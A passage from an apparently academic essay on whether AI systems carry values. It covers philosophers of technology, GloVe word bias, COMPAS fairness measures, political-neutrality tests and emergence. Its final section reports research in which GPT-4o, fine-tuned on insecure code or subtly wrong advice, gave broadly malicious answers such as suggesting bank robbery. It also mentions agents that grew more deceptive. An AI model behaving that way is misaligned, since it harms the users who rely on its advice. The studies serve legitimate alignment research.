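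The ranking program's penalty fails this condition, since nobody designed the program to disadvantage carers. On this account, the preference is not a value the program carries. If the developer meant the program to be fair, Van de Poel and Kroes can still describe what went wrong, because the developer intended fairness and the program did not embody it.

In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI. He treated an AI system as a special kind of sociotechnical system, one that also contains artificial agents and the technical norms that regulate how they behave towards the rest of the system. Such a system can embody fairness if people successfully design it for fairness. But because artificial agents adapt, it can lose the values its designers gave it. If the developer had found and removed the penalty, and the program had then relearned it from the managers' latest decisions, van de Poel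 could say that the program no longer embodied fairness. His account would not let him say that it had acquired an opposing value, because he still requires an intention, as Swoboda and Lauwaert report.

### What an artefact makes more likely

Michael Klenk's 2021 account bases an artefact's values on its affordances, the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances, rather than on its designer's intentions. A bench makes sitting more likely, and bars across the seat make sleeping there much less likely. Affordances depend on the artefact, its users and its surroundings. Klenk argues that people have reason to value these properties, and that artefacts therefore embody values. He objects to van de Poel and Kroes that if only the designer's intention counts, an artefact's values can never change after it is made.

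The ranking program easily meets Klenk's condition. A recruiter who starts at the top of the list is less likely to interview a woman who spent two years nursing her father, whatever the developer intended or the recruiter thinks of carers. The effect would shrink if the company made recruiters read every application before they saw the ranking, which is consistent with Klenk's view that affordances vary with circumstances.

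But almost everything has some tendency of this sort. Kitchen knives make stabbings more likely, and stairs make falls more likely. If each of these tendencies counts as a value, we again have too many values, as Pitt complained. Someone who takes Klenk's approach needs a way to pick out the tendencies that matter, perhaps by how strong they are and how easily an ordinary user could avoid them.

### Material properties

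Miller looks for values in an artefact's material properties, which he thinks make it part of the moral and political order. He rejects Pitt's definition, because someone can value the beauty of mathematics without being moved to do anything about it. For Miller, a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He then gives a condition that is enough for an artefact to embody a value:

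- It has a function that is value-laden.
- It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
- Those features have no other reasonable justification.

He takes his grimmest example from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. The camps' furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart. No ordinary crematorium would need these features. He also discusses bench dividers, which are a less clear case because a city council could say they help old people stand up.

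The developer of the ranking program could make a similar defence. The settings that produce the penalty help the program to predict whom the managers would have hired, so they have another justification. This does not make the program neutral, because Miller never claims that every value-laden artefact meets his condition. His definition of a value suggests that it is not neutral, since the program uses the gap as a basis for ranking some applicants above others. He also discusses a 2009 complaint about an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and suggests that effects which seem unintended may reveal the makers' unspoken judgements about what their users need. By the same reasoning, the penalty could show that the developer had taken past hiring decisions as a standard of merit without much thought.

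Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts last longer than decisions. To make the New York subway accessible to disabled people, the city would have to dig up much of it, so the original builders' choices still bind people who would choose differently. Software can also outlast the decisions behind it. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks. If the delivery company replaced all its managers with people who admire carers, the program would still mark carers down until someone retrained it. Retraining a program is much easier than rebuilding a subway, but someone first has to notice the problem.

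### Functions nobody intended

Heyndels agrees with Miller that technology can be value-laden, but he thinks Miller's replies would not persuade Pitt. Pitt's argument about location has two premises: that an artefact can embody a value only if people can identify the value in it by observation, and that they cannot.

Miller objects to the demand for observation with the example of a blind woman who loves archery but cannot recognise an excellent archer. He adds that many values in technology work because people overlook them. Heyndels replies that observing involves more than seeing, and that the blind woman could learn a lot from how the archer talks and how long she takes to shoot. He also notes that something can be hard to identify without being impossible to identify. Most people could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosted its owner's posts, but a programmer could.

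Miller also argues that people can read values directly from some artefacts, such as a danger sign. Heyndels replies that Pitt could agree that the sign expresses a concern for safety but still insist that people give it that meaning and that the painted metal itself has no such concern.

Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but it cannot establish that the hammer is bad, because a bad hammer is one that fails at what hammers are for. A full description of an artefact therefore has to include its functions, which researchers identify by ordinary empirical methods, as biologists do for hearts and historians do for bridges. Even the dispute over Moses supports Heyndels, since Joerges and Winner both treated the purpose of the overpasses as something that evidence could settle. Once people know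 what a gas chamber or a sea dike is for, and that it is mostly used for that, they can judge it morally.

An artefact's functions can also change. Dynamite acquired the function of killing people, although by most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend it. Heyndels counts the purposes of later users as well as the designer's, which answers Klenk's objection about change. He also recognises functions that nobody intended, such as contributing to a larger system of inequality. The ranking program would have a function of this kind, because it helps keep carers out of work. Researchers could show this by comparing the scores of applicants who differed only in the gap. Heyndels suggests that such technologies go against the value of fairness, though he is more tentative here than about intended functions.

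Heyndels admits that the idea of contributing to a system is extremely broad, since even a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy. He also writes that the values in artefacts derive from human intentions or from a blameworthy lack of awareness. Suppose a developer tested a program by every known method and still missed that it penalised carers. The rejected carers would be just as badly off, although nobody intended the penalty and nobody was careless. It is unclear whether Heyndels would still count the penalty as a value that the program carries.

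### Programs that choose

Some programs, unlike bridges and benches, choose between options, and Swoboda and Lauwaert use this to argue against Pitt from his own definition of a value. If a value is a preferred state of affairs that motivates action, a program that has a goal and selects actions to reach it has something very similar. AlphaGo, for example, has the goal of winning and selects its moves accordingly. Swoboda and Lauwaert restrict their claim to artificial agents, which pursue goals in some environment without a person directing each step.

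On their account, an artificial agent carries a moral value if its computational model represents that value, uses it to rank the available options and so leads the agent to act on it reliably. Good behaviour alone is not enough. A cash machine gives customers correct information, but it does not carry the value of honesty, because it only follows instructions and contains no representation of that value.

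They support this with experiments that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers had agents play 134 text adventure games, in which the player repeatedly chooses what to do next, and recorded how often each agent lied, stole, killed or did other wrongs. Some agents had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's moral judgements. It scored how immoral each option was, and a bad score lowered the reward the agent expected from that option. These agents behaved better in ten categories of wrongdoing but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4, then a leading language model, to behave like a good person. It behaved better in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse.

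The experiments show that designers can move a program's behaviour towards a moral value, but where that value is remains open to dispute. GPT-4 was the same model with and without the instruction, so Pitt could say that the value belonged to whoever wrote the instruction. The artificial conscience is better evidence that the value is in the program, since it is part of the agent. Pitt could still deny that ranking options amounts to endorsing anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that their agents have beliefs or desires, and they think it is very uncertain whether AI ever could.

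The delivery company's program only partly fits Swoboda and Lauwaert's account. It ranks people but hands the list to a recruiter, so it is hardly an agent in their sense, though it would come closer if it sent the rejections itself. It also contains no representation of fairness or any other moral idea, and simply gives a lower score for a gap. Yet they also interpret the neutrality thesis as the claim that an artefact's design gives no reason to expect its effects to fit a value. By that standard, they could deny that the program is neutral, because anyone who knew about the penalty would expect unfair results. They take no side on whether a value has to be intentional, though they think an intention strengthens the case.

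### Does someone have to intend the value?

Van de Poel and Kroes exclude the unwanted preference because they require an intention. Suppose two companies use ranking programs with identical settings, which penalise carers. The first company's directors ordered the penalty because they dislike hiring carers, while the second company got it by accident. Van de Poel and Kroes would have to say that only the first company's program carries a value, although each applicant would get the same score from both.

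They could reply that an object's history often makes this sort of difference, since even a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. This is a good reply if the question is what the makers were doing or how much blame they deserve. It is less useful to an applicant, or to a recruiter deciding whether to use the program, because both need to know what the program will do.

The neutrality claim is that only the use of an artefact can be good or bad. But a well-meaning recruiter who relies on the accidental program will treat carers just as unfairly as one who relies on the deliberate program. The tendency therefore counts against the neutrality claim whether or not anyone intended it, and the intention requirement looks too strict for testing that claim. Researchers have measured many unwanted leanings in real AI systems, and a definition that excluded them all would miss much of what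 the critics object to.

### What Pitt could still say

Pitt considered a similar case in 2023, when he attributed bias in face recognition programs to the programmers, who had trained them with biased instructions and data. Costa and Andrade object that the programmers may not have been biased. Likewise, the developer of the ranking program wanted no penalty for carers. Pitt could trace the value to the managers who made the hiring decisions, but they may have had nothing against carers either. Perhaps carers had mostly applied for evening shifts that the company was cutting, and the program picked up a coincidence. In that case nobody endorsed penalising carers, and by Pitt's definition there is no value in the program or behind it. He could compare the penalty to a slippery step, which injures people without favouring anyone.

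Pitt's position is consistent, and no test of the program could refute it, because it follows from his definition of a value. But he would have to concede that the program puts carers at a disadvantage whoever uses it, that people can find this out, and that it is a reason not to use the program. Some defenders of neutrality, such as Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, already allow that an artefact can affect the moral assessment of an act. A critic who means no more than this by "value-laden" disagrees with Pitt mainly about a word.

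Miller thinks the dispute is about more than a word. He argues that if a death camp were neutral, engineers would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones before refusing to build it, but they should refuse because the camp itself is evil. Pitt could answer that engineers have nothing to weigh when a device has no decent use.

His weaker thesis, that there are too many values for the claim to be informative, is easier to test on the ranking program. The program may also give higher scores for long service, tidy paperwork and a home near the depot, and it saves the recruiter time. Pitt could ask why we should describe it as disfavouring carers rather than as favouring people who live nearby. A critic can accept both descriptions. Anyone can submit the same application with and without the gap and compare the scores, and the result will be informative however many other factors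 affect the score.

So Pitt can keep his definition and its conclusion that only people have values. But people usually take the comparison with a hammer to mean that a tool does no harm when its user means well, and that is false, because a recruiter who admires carers will get the same list as one who despises them.

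## What values do trained AI systems carry, and who put them there?

The program that marks down carers is hypothetical, but real systems acquire leanings in much the same way, from records of what people have done or written. Values can enter a language model in at least four ways. Developers select the text it learns from, pay people to rate its answers and write principles for it to follow. The business that puts it into a product then adds its own instructions. People chose some of these values, but others went unnoticed until researchers measured them.

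### Prejudice in word statistics

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested whether a program that learns only from text picks up human prejudices. Their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017), predates today's chatbots and is the best-known evidence on what AI systems learn from text. Bryson is also the leading defender of owning AI.

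They used GloVe, a program that represents each word as a list of about 300 numbers. It computes the numbers from the words that occur nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used, unchanged, a version that GloVe's makers had already trained on 840 billion words of web text, so they could not have tuned it to give the result they expected.

For comparison they took the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into pairs while a computer times them. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than the other way round. GloVe has no reaction times, so the researchers measured how similar the lists of numbers were:

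1. For each flower, they took its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant words. They did the same for each insect.
2. They subtracted the insects' average score from the flowers' average score.
3. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, which gives an effect size. By convention, psychologists call 0.8 large.
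4. They regrouped the words at random to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as big.

The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50. Names common among white Americans were closer to the pleasant words than names common among black Americans were, with an effect size of 1.41. Men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names to words about family, with an effect size of 1.81. The researchers reproduced every human association they tested. They warned against comparing these figures directly with the human ones, because their "subjects" were words rather than people.

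Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 American occupations, the strength of the link between an occupation's name and female words closely followed the real share of women in that occupation, with a correlation of 0.90. A program can still do harm with an accurate association. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* gives the example of Turkish, which uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". At the time, Google Translate turned the Turkish sentence meaning "he or she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" and the one meaning "he or she is a nurse" into "she is a nurse".

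No such fact explains the result for names. The researchers also tested names from a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 CVs identical except for the name. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview, and GloVe placed those names closer to the pleasant words.

Nobody chose these associations, and the people who wrote the web pages weren't trying to teach a program anything. In a blog post about the study, Bryson argued that such associations are part of what words mean, so AI built from large collections of text will learn prejudice along with the rest of that meaning. Caliskan and colleagues made the stronger claim in their preprint that this would happen "inevitably".

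That conclusion is about what a system learns from text, and developers can still change how a finished product uses what it has learned. The published paper recommended stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable, perhaps by adding rules to such a system. Narayanan likewise thought people should decide openly which biases to accept rather than try to sanitise language. Chatbot developers now make many such decisions, though not always openly.

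### From web text to a chatbot

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a stack of layers, each of which inherits something from the layer below. It distinguishes between the outlook of the people who make a layer, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results. This distinction helps show which values somebody chose.

The values in a trained AI system start with its training text. Millions of authors contribute their values without knowing it, and developers decide which websites, languages and kinds of material to include. Some developers choose a viewpoint deliberately. Te Hiku Media, for example, builds Māori language models from texts that remain under the community's control. But a deliberate choice can also have unwanted effects. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, filtered out harmful content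 to protect readers, but the filter also removed African-American English and text about gay and transgender people, so some of those readers hardly appeared in the collection.

In the next stage, human raters usually compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. Developers train a second program to predict these judgements, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The raters bring their own tastes, but the company writes their instructions and decides whom to hire. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention raters in Kenya paid about a dollar an hour. If raters tend to like answers that agree with them, the procedure will reward flattery, even if nobody put it in the instructions.

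Companies also write down principles for their models. Anthropic calls its document for the chatbot Claude a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. A developer can have a model judge answers against such principles, which replaces some of the human rating. Writing principles is the most deliberate way people choose a model's values, and the choice belongs mainly to company staff, although OpenAI has consulted the public about its specification. But principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm can conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that models often fail to follow their constitutions.

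For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote a large number of requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and put them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. When a specification doesn't settle a case, something else in the model's training does, and the people who wrote the specification may not know what it is.

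The last route is the operator's instructions, which developers call the system prompt: text that the business running a product places before the user's conversation. It can set the chatbot's name, tone, priorities and limits. Suppose a chain of care homes offers families a free chatbot and instructs it to mention the safety of residential care before anything else. A man who asks about his ageing father will then get an answer that favours the chain's interest, and he probably won't know that someone at the chain chose the value behind it. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that most platforms keep their system prompts private and tell their models to conceal them.

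The four routes differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. An operator can rewrite an instruction in a minute, while developers may have to retrain a model to undo an effect of the text it was trained on. It is also hard to tell which route produced a given answer. If the chatbot advises the man to put his father's safety first, the source could be the operator's instruction, a principle about avoiding harm, cautious raters or the opinions of people who write online about ageing parents.

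### COMPAS and the choice between fairness measures

Murray-Rust and colleagues think "bias" is the wrong word for most of this. A bias is a departure from some standard, and an open conversation has no such standard. They would rather ask what position a model's answers come from. They accept the word for systems that make decisions about people, where the law or a benchmark can provide the standard. But even there, reasonable standards can conflict, as a dispute over a risk score called COMPAS showed.

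American criminal justice agencies use COMPAS to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) from its maker, Northpointe, the score works like a car insurer's estimate of accident risk. It compares a person's characteristics with those of a reference group of offenders and reports the result on a scale from 1 to 10. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe it as basically a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, which turns questionnaire answers into a probability of another arrest. Some accounts imply instead that COMPAS learns from judges' earlier decisions, in which case it would repeat the judges' prejudices.

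So the COMPAS score predicts arrests rather than imitating judges. Prejudice can still affect the score, because the police decide whom to arrest. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) notes that COMPAS also counts a person's earlier charges. If the police search one neighbourhood more often than another, residents of the first will have longer records for the same behaviour.

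In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. According to the Toronto slides, COMPAS wrongly marked 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as likely reoffenders, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. It missed 28.0% of the black defendants who did reoffend and 47.7% of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. COMPAS's maker, now called Equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

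Both sides had a point. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out how they could both be right, using four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

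Northpointe relied on equal precision, which means that a high-risk label is as likely to be correct for a black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica looked for equal false-negative and false-positive rates, which means that black and white defendants who behave alike face the same risk of a wrong label.

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The score misses 40% of them and flags the other 300. Since precision is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in total, including 200 who do not reoffend. The group contains 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 0.40.

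In the second group the base rate is 0.3, and the score flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders. These are again 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 300 people in all, including 120 who do not reoffend. Those 120 are about 0.17 of the 700 people in this group who do not reoffend. A person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second, although the score treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's standard.

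The same steps work for any figures. The share of a group whom the score flags correctly is p × (1 − miss rate). Multiplying this by (1 − precision) / precision gives the share whom it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. A designer could instead equalise the false-positive rates by cutting the number of people wrongly flagged in the first group from 200 to about 86, which would lower that group's rate to 0.17 without changing its miss rate. Precision in that group would then rise to about 0.78, so a high-risk label would be more reliable there than in the other group. In the Broward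 County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

This could happen without anyone at Northpointe disliking black defendants. The score met one standard of fairness at the expense of another, whether or not its designers had noticed the choice. The cutoff for "high risk" also involves a choice about how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not have. Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 times as bad to more than 15 times.

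A defender of the neutrality claim can point out that the harm depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova similarly observes that if a high score leads to a longer sentence, the group with more false positives suffers, but some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there the same people might benefit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the score is harmful in itself. It does not make the score neutral between the two standards, because a judge who wanted the other kind of fairness would need a different score or a different cutoff for each group.

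### Can a language model be politically neutral?

In July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, which the order calls truth-seeking. They should also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

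In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply the order by putting the two principles into their contracts, asking sellers for documents such as training summaries and acceptable use policies, and giving users a way to report answers that broke the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order also lets a seller comply by disclosing the judgements built into its model, for example by showing the agency its system prompt.

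The order treats neutrality as something developers have to achieve, which implies that a language model may lack it. Its ban covers partisan judgements that developers encode intentionally, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That includes a good deal of what enters a model through principles and system prompts, but much less of what enters through training text. For example, a developer who left GloVe's associations with black names unchanged would have encoded nothing on purpose, while one who corrected them might have to explain why the correction was not ideological.

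The two principles can also conflict, depending on what "neutral" means. It can mean treating requests from the left and the right alike. Anthropic tested for this in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political sides. The share of pairs that models treated even-handedly ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's models scored 94% and 95%, though the company designed the test and used one of its models as the main grader.

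Such a test can reveal a model that writes a full essay for one party and three grudging sentences for the other. But if one party denies something for which the evidence is overwhelming, a model cannot both report the evidence truthfully and give the two parties' claims equal support. As with COMPAS, a developer who wants an unbiased system first has to decide what "unbiased" means.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*, also from 2025. They argued that complete neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what it is, and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They still held that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposed eight techniques for getting closer to it. This seems right. The impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't excuse gross bias, and the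 gap between 66% and 97% matters to users even if nobody can define 100%. But because people disagree about what neutrality is, a buyer who asks for a neutral model should specify how to test for it.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences more general than the leanings that political tests measure. They gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a certain number of lives, and asked which the model preferred. They drew many pairs from a set of 500 outcomes and presented the options in both orders. Then they tested whether the choices fit a single scale, on which the higher of two outcomes would usually be chosen.

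Such a scale fitted the choices of larger and more capable models well, and those choices contained fewer circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". One unpleasant finding concerned OpenAI's GPT-4o. They calculated from its choices that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose that figure.

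Other researchers doubt that such results describe anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined attempts to measure which cultures' values a model shares. They found that leading models' answers changed a great deal when the format of the questions changed. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also did not reliably predict its agreement on others. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which the framing of the question accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire.

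Older models had the same weakness. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes tests of two Google models from 2022, LaMDA and PaLM. Their answers about family and religion changed depending on whether the question asked how important or how unimportant these were. She argues that a prompt helps produce the answer it is supposed to measure. She responded by averaging over many wordings and comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers in different countries.

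These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model's choices can form a consistent scale when every question has one format and a different scale when the format changes. A forced choice may also create a preference. Someone who must pick one of two strangers to save will name somebody, even if she thinks their lives are worth the same. The exchange rate for lives is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-4o would have answered a hospital asking for advice on allocating beds. To find that out, someone would have to test it on such requests.

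In *Values in the Wild*, another study from 2025, Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary use by having Claude classify the values in about 308,000 real conversations that called for some judgement. The most common were practical values such as helpfulness and professionalism. Many others appeared mainly in particular settings, such as healthy boundaries in advice about relationships. In 28% of the conversations, Claude's replies strongly supported the values that users expressed, and in 3% they strongly resisted them. Because the classifier and the chatbot came from the same company, they may share blind spots. But the study suggests that many of the values a chatbot expresses depend on who is talking to it and about what.

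That gives some support to defenders of neutrality. If a chatbot mostly adopts its user's values, it is more like a tool than the term "value systems" suggests. But they still have to account for the 3%, and for the developers' choice to make a system that goes along with its users up to a point.

### Favouring a value and holding one

The claim that a model's answers favour a value describes a pattern, which anyone can test for in the same way as the ranking program's penalty. The claim that the model holds the value is stronger. A person who values honesty cares about it, treats it as a reason for acting, and will usually stick to it even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Evidence of a pattern in a model's answers does not establish that the model does any of these things.

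Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values without having goals of their own. A living thing must keep feeding and repairing itself to survive, so some things are good for it and others bad. Evolution has given it internal signals that track the difference. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model produces answers for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, and on Heylighen's account nothing is at stake for it. He thinks it has still learned from human text what people care about, and that it could not give relevant answers otherwise.

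This explains how a system could favour values without holding them, but the argument has a weakness. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, criteria by which someone consistently ranks options. By that definition, a model that ranked options consistently would have values. He excludes such a model only by adding that values of one's own must come from a drive to stay alive. But people also hold values that do nothing for their survival, such as wanting strangers to flourish after they themselves have died. Heylighen could trace these values to evolution too, but a critic may then ask why natural selection can give a being values of its own and training cannot.

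The argument from consistency is no stronger, since a chess program ranks positions consistently and few people would say that it values its king's safety. Consistent preferences would be better evidence if they held under different wordings, guided what a system did as well as what it said, and survived instructions to the contrary. The models that Khan and colleagues studied did badly on the first of these tests. There is some evidence that models can pass the third, since Murray-Rust and colleagues cite studies in which a model's own position persisted while it played a character that researchers had assigned. People's survey answers also shift with the wording, so instability alone does not prove that a system holds no values.

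Whether the neutrality claim is true does not depend on how this dispute ends. No one claims that GloVe holds values, yet it placed one set of names closer to "happy" and another closer to "filth".

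## Does unintended behaviour show that AI is more than a tool?

GloVe's prejudices were unintended as well as unfair, and unintended behaviour is the basis of a different objection to calling AI a tool. Under the control claim, people can trace what a system does to what its designers or users intended. Critics of instrumentalism reply that so much of what learning systems now do is unintended that the word "tool" no longer fits them. They often call such behaviour "emergent", but the word has at least four meanings.

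### Four meanings of "emergent"

- Unprogrammed behaviour is behaviour that no designer individually specified.
- Unpredicted behaviour is behaviour that nobody foresaw, and perhaps nobody could have.
- Scale-dependent behaviour is absent from small models and present in larger ones.
- Collective behaviour arises when many systems interact, though none of them would produce it alone.

Behaviour can be emergent in one of these senses but not the others. If a chatbot answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the answer is unprogrammed, because no developer wrote it, but it is predictable. A Friday evening traffic jam is collective, but it is also predictable.

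Researchers do not always distinguish these senses. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some studies call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow, while others mean only that nobody explicitly trained the model for it, as with legal reasoning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a stricter usage, which excludes abilities that improve smoothly with size and counts only improvements that nobody could have extrapolated.

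Critics' arguments rely on different senses of "emergent behaviour". Gunkel's argument against the control claim requires behaviour that is unprogrammed and that the designers could not foresee in detail. The argument that a harm leaves nobody to blame requires the harm to have been unpredictable, since people can be blamed for what they should have foreseen. Arguments from the surprising abilities of large models require those abilities to depend on scale, and concerns about crowds of AI agents rely on the collective sense.

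### Abilities that appear with scale

In the first years of large chatbots, some critics of instrumentalism relied on abilities that appear only in larger models. They took the idea from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which *Emergence* (2025) credits with making talk of a "phase transition" in language models rigorous. Wei and colleagues gave models of different sizes tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, every model below a certain size did no better than guessing, and larger models did far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the abilities that researchers have described this way.

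Some of these abilities had moral content, such as recognising offensive remarks that mixed Hindi and English. Critics argued that nobody could reduce such an ability to the intentions of designers or users, and that the system was therefore more than a neutral instrument.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the other digits. If researchers give credit only for a perfect answer, the model's chance of getting credit is p¹⁰. That chance is about 0.1% when p is 0.5, 3% when p is 0.7 and 35% when p is 0.9. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted such results with continuous measures, most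 of the curves became smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps might be real, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports later studies that found jumps even with continuous measures. It also describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text in its prompt after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That change came at a point in each model's training, not at a particular model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures that shifted together in small models, which suggests that real, sudden reorganisation does not require a large model. The 2022 claim therefore no longer holds in its simple form, but nobody has shown that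 every jump is an illusion.

Critics of instrumentalism have little reason to care whether abilities appear suddenly or improve smoothly, since both kinds are equally unprogrammed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a hypothetical world in which people had only ever built large models. Nobody there could call an ability scale-dependent, because there would be no small models for comparison, but the large models would be exactly the same as ours. If a large model's abilities make it more than a tool, that must be because of what it can do, not because a smaller model couldn't do it.

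### The tool and the machine

Gunkel's objection does not depend on scale. He argues that instrumentalists treat all technology as tools, although some of it consists of machines. He takes the distinction from Hegel, who defined a machine as a self-sufficient tool in his Jena lectures of 1805–07, and from Karl Marx, who complained that experts in mechanics called tools simple machines and machines complex tools. For Marx, the difference was whether the worker or the device did the work. A weaver uses a shuttle, but a power loom, once started, operates its own shuttle and so replaces the weaver rather than the weaver's tool.

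The self-driving car is Gunkel's clearest modern illustration. It is still a car, made of much the same parts and used for the same journeys, but it replaces the driver. He concludes that such machines are designed to replace a human agent, so a theory that treats them as a human agent's instruments misdescribes them.

The Go program AlphaGo, which learned through training, also made moves its designers could not foresee. It combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. Graepel, one of its creators, called its moves "an emergent phenomenon from the training". The unpredictability was deliberate, because a program limited to moves its designers could think of would have been unlikely to beat a champion. Gunkel asks who won the match. Most reports credited AlphaGo rather than the engineers, and one published ranking listed it as the second-best player in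 the world.

Gunkel's distinction is real, but it weakens instrumentalism less than he suggests. Marx's machines did not learn, and a mill owner could predict a loom's behaviour far better than a weaver's, so a machine can take a worker's place without any emergent behaviour. The loom was also still a means to somebody's end. It stopped being the weaver's tool and became the mill owner's, which was much of what Marx objected to. The instrumental definition says that a technology is a means to human ends, whether or not anyone holds it in their hand.

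Giving AlphaGo the credit does not settle the question either. Newspapers say that a horse won the Derby, and the owner collects the prize. AlphaGo does show that a designer need not have had each action in mind. A defender of the control claim can accept this and say that people need to intend only the goal. A better counterexample would then be a system that acts against its makers' goals.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

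Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case by accident and reported it in 2025. They were fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for computer code, each with a reply containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

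At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) soon reproduced and extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on wrong answers in any of the fields misbehaved broadly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. When someone who needed money quickly asked a model trained on bad car advice for ideas, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

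The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model no bad answers to copy and only rewarded it for producing bad answers of its own. It was quite easy to reverse. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% of answers, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

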